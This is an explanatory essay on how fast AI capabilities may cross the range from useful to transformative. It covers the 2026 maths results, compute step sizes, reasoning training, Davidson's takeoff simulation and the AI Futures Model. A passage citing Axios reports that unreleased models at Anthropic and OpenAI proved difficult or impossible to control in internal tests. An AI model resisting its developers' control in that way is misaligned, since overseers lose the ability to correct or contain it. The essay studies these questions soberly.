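Spending explains less of the sudden results than the number of attempts might suggest. DeepMind spent a few hundred dollars per problem in May. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. AI companies could easily have spent that a year earlier, but Litt's assessment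 in January suggests that the models of the time would have solved few of the problems. The zeta function result was an exception to OpenAI's usual procedure and may have needed far more computing power.

Attention certainly increased. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* objects to a Caltech event where people would try to solve research problems with $2 million in credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. It accuses AI companies of an "arms race" to be first to prove prominent conjectures. Trying a problem had also become very easy. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, jokes that you only need to give a model a link to the problem and some encouragement, then wait an hour or two. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. METR warns that simple prompts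 can hide expertise, since somebody still has to choose the problems, train the model and check the answers.

The models themselves may also have improved suddenly. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* argues that OpenAI tried the August problems because the new model was substantially better at scientific reasoning. Epoch's index shows no comparable jump, and the top-scoring model in November was only about six months ahead of the trend. Averaging many skills could hide a larger jump in one of them, but GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher in mathematics than overall.

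The order of the results also suggests fairly steady progress. AI solved minor Erdős problems in January, an important one in May and several major problems in August. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a partial result in October, six weeks earlier, although the two came from different companies. Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the partial result a strong intermediate step that nobody had expected to see without a proof of the hypothesis itself. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he also wonders how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill at using AI and how much reflects better models and more compute, and concludes that it was "surely some of both".

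Release timing can explain some of the bunching. A developer that solves 60 problems a month and publishes them after six months will appear to have solved 360 in a day. OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model, so outsiders couldn't follow its progress. But timing can't explain why 32 of the most-discussed problems were solved in six months, because the announcements were spread over that period and the earlier record was four in a year.

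The most likely explanation on this evidence is that steadily improving models became able to solve many open problems at about the same time, just as companies began trying far more of them. Compounding probably played only a small part, since the typical October result took only hours. A moderate jump in mathematical ability would also fit the figures. Distinguishing these two explanations would require giving older and newer models the same problems with the same budget.

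The largest gap in the evidence is the number of failures. Hobbyists rarely report the problems their chatbots failed to solve, and companies have little reason to publicise their own failures. Even OpenAI's figures are hard to compare. Leech and colleagues cite a success rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, against 9.3% in October and the 2% implied by the August rumour. The lists of problems may have differed greatly in difficulty, or the rumour may be wrong. It is also unclear how many times the model tried each of the 4,000 problems.

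### Is mathematics a guide to other work?

Mathematicians can use a model that fails nine times out of ten, because they can often check an answer much more easily than they can find one. For 42% of the October problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When checking isn't automatic, failures are more expensive. If an attempt costs *c*, a check costs *k* and the chance of success is *p*, the average cost of each correct result is

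(*c* + *k*) / *p*.

Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $300 and succeeds 9.3% of the time. If checking is free, each correct result costs about $3,200. That rises to about $25,000 if an expert has to spend $2,000 worth of time checking each attempt. Some work, such as operating on a patient, allows no second attempt, so an AI with a low success rate would be useless there however cheap it was.

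However, having results that are easy to check isn't enough to make a field surge. METR compared mathematics with two other fields where results are fairly easy to check: finding software vulnerabilities and optimisation, which means making programs faster or more efficient. Reports of vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. The project behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. But METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept improving at about its usual 50 rating points a year.

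METR considers several explanations. People may spend more on finding vulnerabilities, the work may suit language models better, AI companies may keep their own efficiency gains secret, or the data may be poor. The type of measure could also matter. A proof or a vulnerability counts only once someone has found it, while a chess rating rises a little with each improvement. If AI's ability grows steadily, the number of finished proofs can jump when many become possible at once, but a rating should rise more smoothly. This would be the same issue as in the dispute over emergent abilities, which concerned test scores rather than discoveries.

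Even a surge of correct results may have little immediate effect outside the field. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expects that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find uses for some of them. This delay would resemble the adoption lag in business.

Office work could show a similar jump if employers accept only complete work. In Epoch's November test, the best model met 82% of the requirements but completed no task to an employee's standard. If each task had ten independent requirements, a model that met 82% of requirements would complete 14% of tasks perfectly, and one that met 98% would complete 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, and the last ones are probably the hardest. Where a colleague can fix the remaining mistakes quickly, the value of the work would rise much more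 gradually than the share of perfect tasks.

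## When do compute and algorithms themselves advance in jumps?

The trend in effective compute is a line drawn through separate training runs, so even if the average growth rate stayed constant, AI could cross a narrow range of effective compute without anyone releasing a model within it.

### How many models land in the window

Suppose each new training run has *S* OOMs more effective compute than the last, and the window is *W* OOMs wide. Nobody knows in advance where the window begins, so treat every starting point between two runs as equally likely. The expected number of models inside the window is then

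*W* / *S*.

With a window of half an OOM and steps of one OOM, the expected number of models inside the window is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance that one model lands there and otherwise none does. When the window *W* is narrower than the step *S*, the chance of skipping it is 1 − *W* / *S*. The table gives that chance for several windows and step sizes.

| Window | Steps of 0.25 OOMs | Steps of 1 OOM | Steps of 2 OOMs |
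|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOMs | 0% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 OOMs | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 OOM | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 OOMs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Uneven steps can make a skipped window more likely. With even steps of one OOM, a half-OOM window has a 50% chance of falling entirely inside a step and being skipped. If steps alternate between 0.2 and 1.8 OOMs, the average is still one OOM, but the chance rises to 65%, because the window fits inside the larger step for 1.3 of every 2 OOMs of possible starting points.

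### The size of recent steps

OpenAI used to increase training compute in large jumps between models. Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*. Most other leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

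Training compute may again jump by an order of magnitude at a time. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov estimates that the largest training runs will use 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 2026, 2×10^28 in 2028 and 2.2×10^29 in 2031, which would be increases of about fifteenfold and elevenfold. The first figure is his guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that its leading models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

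A big step in training compute doesn't have to be a big step in ability. On Epoch AI's index, the thirteen record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026 were on average 2.2 points apart, or about eight weeks of progress. If 14 points correspond very roughly to 1.7 OOMs, the average step was about a quarter of an OOM. A half-OOM window would be about four points wide, and only the six-point step from o1-mini to o1 in late 2024 was larger than that. A window placed at random in this period would have had about a 7% chance of fitting inside that step.

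GPT-6 Astra is a more recent test. It was OpenAI's largest training project so far, and its first to use more than 100,000 chips for pretraining at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Lü, 2026). Epoch first scored it at 166, 3.5 points above the June record, which is almost exactly the gain expected from three more months on the old trend.

### What fills the gaps

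The formula treats AI development as a single line of models, but several companies train models at different times. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the top score rose by 0.55 units a year, so the best model was less than five months of progress ahead of the tenth.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts notable models that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is three a year, and on the current trend there would be eleven a year by 2030. If these models were evenly spaced on a log scale, a range of half an order of magnitude near the top would contain one or two of them a year at the historical rate and five or six at the projected rate.

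Competing developers have released models that fill large gaps in training compute. Grok 4 used about 14 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. Claude Opus 4, released seven weeks before Grok 4, probably falls about halfway between them, although Epoch calls its estimate for that model speculative.

A model that fills a gap can serve as a warning only if it is released before the stronger one. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, no earlier model had scored between 137 and 142 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released within the next ten weeks, scored in that range. They gave researchers weaker systems to study but came too late to warn them about o1.

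A developer can also get advance notice from its own smaller models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* points out that a company with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Such a company could therefore try a new method at several sizes before committing to the largest.

Partly trained versions fill the remaining gaps. Developers save copies of a model during training, and on a cluster of constant size, the compute used rises in proportion to time. A run has used 32% of its compute when it is half an order of magnitude from the end, so a 90-day run spends its last two months in that half order of magnitude. Researchers could test a saved copy every week. These copies tend to be worse than a finished model trained with the same compute, because developers plan the training schedule around the end of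 the run, and the later stages of training may improve the model a lot. The copies also stay inside the company, so outsiders learn from them only if the developer reports its results.

### When spending can jump

An overhang is a stock of unused compute, money or ideas that allows a sudden catch-up. AI has had a large spending overhang because the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson thought that this share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and that the room for growth would shrink to one or two by 2030. He expected the share to triple each year once investors recognised AI's value, until it reached a limit.

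His estimate of two to three years for a window of two OOMs comes from these figures. The share triples each year, so it grows tenfold, or one OOM, in about 2.1 years. Better chips, better algorithms and a larger global budget add about 0.4 OOMs a year, or 0.8 over the same period. The remaining 0.2 OOMs take a few more months.

This is a fast climb rather than a jump, but a developer could also produce a jump by moving a lot of compute into one run. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. If each chip did 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for training, OpenAI's chips could have done about 5×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, ten times the compute of Grok 4. All the world's chips could have done a hundred times Grok 4's compute. OpenAI could therefore have crossed a half-OOM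 window in one run with about a third of its chips.

For such a run, the company would also have to take chips away from paying customers and from the experiments it uses to work out how to train the model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP needed at least 200,000 chips when OpenAI had about 500,000. The chips are also spread over many data centres, and the company might not have enough good training data.

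Renting compute from a rival is quick but adds fairly little. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch thinks Anthropic probably already had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025, so the deal added at most 30%, or about a tenth of an order of magnitude.

The first human-level skills might persuade a developer to use its overhang. This is a problem for the continuous view, because compute would then jump as AI entered the window, whatever its average growth rate had been before. Part of that overhang is already gone. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking all the rest would increase its total by at most one order of magnitude. But training runs had grown more slowly than the supply of chips, and Epoch warned in September 2025 that the growth of training compute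 could "come back with a vengeance".

### Did reasoning training break the trend?

A new training method can raise effective compute without new chips. The clearest recent case is reasoning training, in which a model tries many problems and receives a reward when its answer is right. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. That would cut a $200 million pretraining run to $20 million, with later training still at $2 million.

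Taken literally, that figure means one idea produced a gain of almost one OOM, enough to cross a narrow window. The gain equals about seven months of progress at the current estimate of 1.7 OOMs a year, or two years at Davidson's average. The real figure varies by benchmark, and developers spent more on experiments to learn how to use the method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has sped up. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checks how well each curve predicts later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It was a set of unusual programming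 tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

The jump itself was modest. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about 13 months of progress at the rate of models without reasoning, 6 points a year. The faster growth has mattered more, since two years at 14 points a year add 16 points more than two years at 6. But the timing doesn't match exactly, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth on the index nearly doubled around April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

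The gains are largest in skills where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. If the skills being considered also include judgement and taste, a method that improves only the checkable ones doesn't shorten the time between the first and last skills reaching human level. It may even lengthen that time, by speeding up the first skills more than the last.

Several researchers expected the faster pace to fade. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable part of their compute for reasoning training and could no longer multiply that amount cheaply. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) suggested that the gains from reasoning might soon level off. Epoch's index showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

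Another jump came in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's version of the index rose by about eight points in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6, a rise that would have taken roughly six months at the earlier rate. The figure in the title comes from a steeper slope Anthropic fitted to the same data. Anthropic credited human research but kept the details secret, and a larger training run may also have contributed. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, so the jump seems to have been specific to Mythos Preview.

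### An algorithm that needs little compute

Reasoning training improved language models without replacing them, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom and Doom* (2025) that AGI will probably come from a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, that needs far less compute. A small group might then build it on modest hardware. Byrnes thinks that once the new approach does anything impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research.

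Byrnes's main reason is that the core of intelligence may be fairly simple. Language models imitate human writing, but he expects the new kind of AI to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the research would then come before the AI was useful for anything. If researchers got stuck, they could draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers, a kind of overhang of ideas.

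Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replies that people would build weaker versions of the new algorithm first. They could combine these with language models, or train them partly on human examples, so that the new method joined the old trend gradually. They could also run an inefficient version on a huge cluster before they could run an efficient one on a gaming computer. He expects more than a year between the two, and expects the earlier system to automate large parts of AI research.

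Greenblatt gives the example of an algorithm that at first needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would take three years if efficiency rose tenfold a year, and ten years if it doubled each year. A simple idea can also take a long time to get right. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but the models took many years to develop.

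The brain's evolution gives Greenblatt some support. Evolution could only keep changes that were useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably has many parts that each helped on their own. But researchers who copy a finished brain don't have to find the parts in the order they evolved. They may have nothing that works until the last part is in place, as can happen when someone copies a steam engine piece by piece.

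Byrnes thinks the weaker versions would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, so nobody would see them as close to AGI. The better language models become, the longer a rival method can improve without beating them at anything. Its eventual success would be more surprising but would add less, because language models would already be doing much of the work it could do.

### How much does the low base rate count?

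AI Impacts calls a more general version of this idea the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence is simple, people might discover it in a few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step could be a huge advance. A jump would follow only if the key idea is still undiscovered. If deep learning is already the right algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which would normally give continuous progress.

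AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. To expect one in AI, we would need evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare for technologies that could make a lot of money. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which he thinks people could have invented years earlier. Few people had been working on any of these, whereas thousands now work on AI.

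AI Impacts found that jumps of ten or more years' progress are rare. This low base rate is good evidence against a jump of that size, but much weaker evidence against one large enough to cross a narrow window. A window half an OOM wide is one year of progress at Davidson's average rate and about three and a half months at the current estimate. The one-off gain from reasoning training fell far short of ten years' progress but was large enough to skip a window that wide.

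### Chess and Go

Chess and Go show how much the method can matter. In 1967 a chess program beat a person in a tournament for the first time. The chess machine Belle reached master rank in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, so going from master to champion took 14 years and about three orders of magnitude more search speed.

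Go programs were weak for decades. In 2013 one of the best, Crazy Stone, needed a four-stone head start to beat a leading professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion without a head start in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Go programs went from strong amateur level to the top in about three years, and the step from lesser professional to the top took five months.

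AI can cross the human range even faster within a single training run. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best human between the 15th and 40th hours of one run, as its cumulative training compute grew a little less than threefold. Greenblatt warns that such figures make progress look too fast, and that the final version, which had a larger network, seems to have needed more compute to pass the same levels. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times the compute (1.5 to 2.5 OOMs).

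The figures for the two games aren't directly comparable, since Deep Blue's describe the speed of play and AlphaGo Zero's the cost of training. But the reasons for the different pace are fairly clear. Chess programmers kept mostly to one method, searching through possible moves and scoring positions with hand-written rules, and improved it as hardware got faster. In Go, neural networks that could judge a position replaced much of the old approach, at the same time as Google, which owned DeepMind, began spending far more on computing power than earlier Go programmers had.

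Byrnes compares today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt accepts the comparison but concludes that language models would automate a large part of human work first, and that a new method would then pass the best people over a year or two using an enormous amount of compute. That would be fast, but it wouldn't come unexpectedly from a small project.

### Models that stay inside the company

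Even if a company's models improve gradually, the public may see a jump. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

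A release delay creates a jump only when its length changes. If a company always releases its models three months late, the public sees the same curve three months later. But if the company stops releasing models for a year while they improve by 14 points on Epoch's index, and then releases the latest one, the public sees a year's progress in a day. At 1.7 OOMs a year, three and a half months without a release would be enough to hide an entire half-OOM window.

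Rivals limit how large the public jump can be, because a company that withholds its models can hide only its lead over the companies that still release theirs. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about five points less than the best public model, which put it four to five months behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped releasing models then, and Moonshot had kept its pace, the public would have had a model as good as the June leader by the end of the year.

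Other evidence suggests that internal models are ahead of released ones, but doesn't show by how much. GPT-6 Astra had helped solve open mathematical problems a month before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced its release, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also relied on an unreleased model. Globaia reports that METR found a faster trend in Anthropic's models than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

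OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Some people would prefer that companies keep their strongest models internal and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would then see proofs and other finished work but couldn't test the models that produced it, so they might find out that AI had crossed the window only by seeing what it had already done.

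## What happens if AI speeds up its own development during the crossing?

Dividing the window by the growth rate gives the right crossing time only if the rate stays constant. The rate may rise, because AI research consists largely of cognitive tasks and AI inside the window can do some of them. Each improvement could then make the next one come sooner. AI could therefore cross the last part of the window very quickly, even if no single model was far ahead of the one before.

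### A toy case

A footnote in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy shows how much difference this could make. Let *x* be the fraction of the window that AI still has to cross, so *x* falls from 1 to 0. Without AI's help, the speed is always 1 and the crossing takes one unit of time. With its help, the speed is 1/*x*. This could happen, for example, if AI had taken over all but a fraction *x* of the research tasks, so people could put 1/*x* times as much effort into each of the rest. Progress is then twice as fast at the halfway point, and ten times as fast when a tenth of the window is left.

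At that speed, a short stretch of length d*x* takes a time of *x* d*x*, so the whole crossing takes

∫₀¹ *x* d*x* = 1/2.

AI's help only halves the crossing time, even though the speed rises without limit towards the end, because most of that time is spent in the early part of the window, where AI helps least. The last fraction *f* of the window takes *f*²/2 of the crossing time without AI's help, instead of *f*. The table below applies this to a window of four OOMs, which takes eight years at Davidson's average rate.

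| Fraction of the window left | Speed | Time left without AI's help | Time left with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 years | 4 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.2 | 5 | 19 months | 2 months |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 months | 2 weeks |

AI would cross the second half in only one year, though someone who had watched it take three years to cross the first half might expect another three.

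Davidson's window starts when AI can automate 20% of tasks, which corresponds to *x* = 0.8. From there, the crossing takes 0.32 units of time with AI's help and 0.8 without it, so it is 2.5 times as fast. His full simulation is far more detailed but gives almost the same ratio.

### Davidson's simulation, step by step

The simulation moves forward in short periods and repeats the same calculation for each:

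1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Work out what share of tasks AI can do with that much effective compute.
3. Combine the work of people and AI to get the total amount of research on chips and algorithms.
4. Convert that research into better chips and algorithms, and convert the economic growth from AI into larger training budgets.
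5. Start again with the new figures.

The third step uses the same idea as the toy case. If AI can do a share *a* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *a*). Output can rise further because developers can run huge numbers of AI workers on the automated tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit the increase. Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is 1/(1 − *a*)³. Automating half of all research tasks would therefore multiply output by two to eight, and automating three-quarters would multiply it by four to 64.

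In the fourth step, progress depends on how fast cumulative research grows. Davidson estimates that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times each time cumulative spending on chip research doubles, while each doubling of cumulative research on algorithms gives only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If AI doubled the yearly amount of research and then stopped improving, progress would be twice as fast at first but would slow down again as the cumulative total caught up. In the simulation, the acceleration continues because AI keeps taking over more tasks.

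Research also needs equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold. For research on algorithms, the scarce equipment is computing power for experiments.

He also assumes that investment rises sharply once AI can do about 6% of tasks, and that AI research is slightly easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it might already be able to do 40% of the tasks in AI research.

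With human investment alone, the crossing takes about 12 years in the simulation. This is longer than the eight years from simple division because the simulation includes more bottlenecks. AI's help cuts the crossing time to about five years.

Davidson then ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median crossing time was 2.9 years. A tenth took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. The median is below five years partly because many runs had a narrower window and because AI research was much easier to automate in some of them. Most of the runs that took less than a year either had a narrow window and plenty of room to move more of the world's chips into one training run, or began with much of AI research already automated.

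As in the toy case, most of the acceleration comes near the end. The table shows median doubling times in the simulation.

| Time before AI can automate all tasks | Algorithmic efficiency doubles in | FLOP per dollar doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |

At today's faster growth rate of 1.7 OOMs a year, AI would cross a window of four OOMs in 2.4 years, and a 2.5-fold speed-up would reduce that to about one year. But developers already use AI in their research, so today's rate probably includes some of that speed-up, and applying all of it would count that part twice.

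### What the simulation leaves out

Davidson's simulation does not model training data separately, although developers may need much more of it to teach AI long or unusual tasks. It also assumes that capability improves continuously and that developers start using each new system immediately. He expects only short delays before new systems are used in AI research, because that work is less regulated than most and doesn't depend on customers' trust.

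To allow for such things, he generally lengthened his estimates by about 30%, but he also raised the chance of a crossing in under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI might improve in a jump. His final median was still three years, with a 10% chance that the crossing would take less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20.

Another weakness is that the code calculates the difficulty of every task from just two numbers, the compute needed for full automation and the width of the window. If someone raises the compute needed for the hardest tasks to 1,000 times Davidson's estimate but leaves the 20% mark where it was, the formula makes the easiest tasks easier, cutting the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks about twelvefold. Investors in the simulation then notice AI's value about two and a half years sooner, although nobody has learned anything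 new about weak AI.

### Why a narrower window could delay AGI

In the simulation, if the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a narrower window makes takeoff faster but delays AGI. The window ends at that fixed amount of compute, so narrowing it moves its start closer to the end. AI that can help substantially with research then arrives later and has less time to speed up progress toward AGI.

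Suppose AGI needs ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than today's models have. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one OOM a year until AI enters the window, and by two OOMs a year after that.

| Window | Years until AI enters it | Crossing time | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 8 | 1 year | 9 |
| 4 OOMs | 6 | 2 years | 8 |
| 6 OOMs | 4 | 3 years | 7 |

The widest window gives the slowest takeoff but the earliest AGI. Davidson concluded that AGI would probably arrive before 2060 unless the compute requirement is very high and the window is also narrow, because otherwise weaker AI would speed up the remaining research.

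Yudkowsky was still right that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AGI later. They tend to think AGI is harder to build, whereas this comparison holds the difficulty constant.

The comparison also holds AI's usefulness constant, which may be unrealistic. The window might be wide because many tasks are hard to hand over to AI, and the same difficulty could limit AI's help with research. If AI raised growth by only 10% in the six-OOM case, the crossing would take about five and a half years and AGI would arrive after nine and a half years, later than with the narrow window. Davidson's result holds in his simulation, but it applies to the real world only if whatever widens the window doesn't also make AI much less useful to researchers.

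### Can better algorithms sustain the acceleration alone?

New chip factories take years to build, so the fastest acceleration would have to come from algorithms. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. More efficient algorithms let a developer run more copies on the same chips, and these copies do more research. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

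2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is above one, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. With Davidson's figure of 1.25, each takes 13% less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

Davidson admitted that his figure depends on a shaky estimate of past spending. He put the chance of such a temporary acceleration after AGI at about 65%. Even without it, he expected developers to go from AGI to superintelligence within a year.

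Davidson later studied the question in more detail at Forethought, a research organisation. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. At the current estimate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, three years of progress is about five orders of magnitude, more than Davidson's best guess for the whole window.

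How much this would shorten the crossing depends on when AI can do AI research. The acceleration could cover most of the crossing if research is among the first skills to reach human level, but if it is among the last, the crossing will be nearly over before the acceleration starts.

The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, but they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. If *r* is 1.25, progress accelerates only if doubling the number of AI researchers raises their total output by more than 74%. If output rises by only 60%, each doubling of efficiency takes about 9% longer than the last. More efficient algorithms would reduce the compute needed for many experiments, which partly answers this objection, but the value of some ideas only becomes clear in very large training runs.

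Some steps also have to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report concluding that limits on parallel work could delay an explosive acceleration even if AI supplied millions of researchers. A 90-day training run takes 90 days regardless of the number of researchers. These limits matter most when the window is narrow. Crossing a window of half an OOM takes only about three and a half months at the current estimate, so a developer might do it with a single training run, and AI's help during the crossing could hardly shorten it.

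### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, published a newer forecast, the AI Futures Model, which ties these ideas to measurements of AI systems. It divides the automation of AI research into three stages. AI first takes over programming, then learns to choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best people do, and finally improves itself without people.

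The first stage ends with the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project originally estimated how much effective compute this requires using METR's time horizon, which measures the programming tasks AI can complete by how long they take people.

The second stage depends on what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. With Lifland's settings in the December version, better taste alone usually wasn't enough to keep progress accelerating once AI did all the research. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution took 20% longer than the last, but the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. Growing computing power and better programming also help, so takeoff could still be fast. Lifland's overall estimate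 was a 30% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three.

These forecasts have changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now estimate that the time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

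Changes this large reflect how little evidence there is for some of the inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in the simpler model. One of the 33 sets how much easier or harder each further doubling of the time horizon becomes. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

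In its next update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all of them and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

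By Kokotajlo's figures, the time needed to reach an automated coder depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up programmers. He estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiplier minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the true multiplier was only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives more than three and a half years.

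The group also began to simulate the training run of the leading AI model, since developers usually have to train a new model before they can benefit from a better training method. This made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower. The updated forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no political delays.

### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

Much of the evidence on uplift comes from asking researchers how much AI helps them. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, the average answer was a fourfold speed-up, but people tend to overestimate such gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

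Records of completed work are more useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours. If the researcher gives it to an agent, checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. At a success rate of 23%, each task takes the researcher 2.8 hours on average. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast as without AI.

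OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Under the same assumptions, they would cut a project with one three-hour task of each kind from six hours to 3.9. Even if the agents monitored perfectly, the project would still take 3.25 hours, so the coding task would keep it from going twice as fast.

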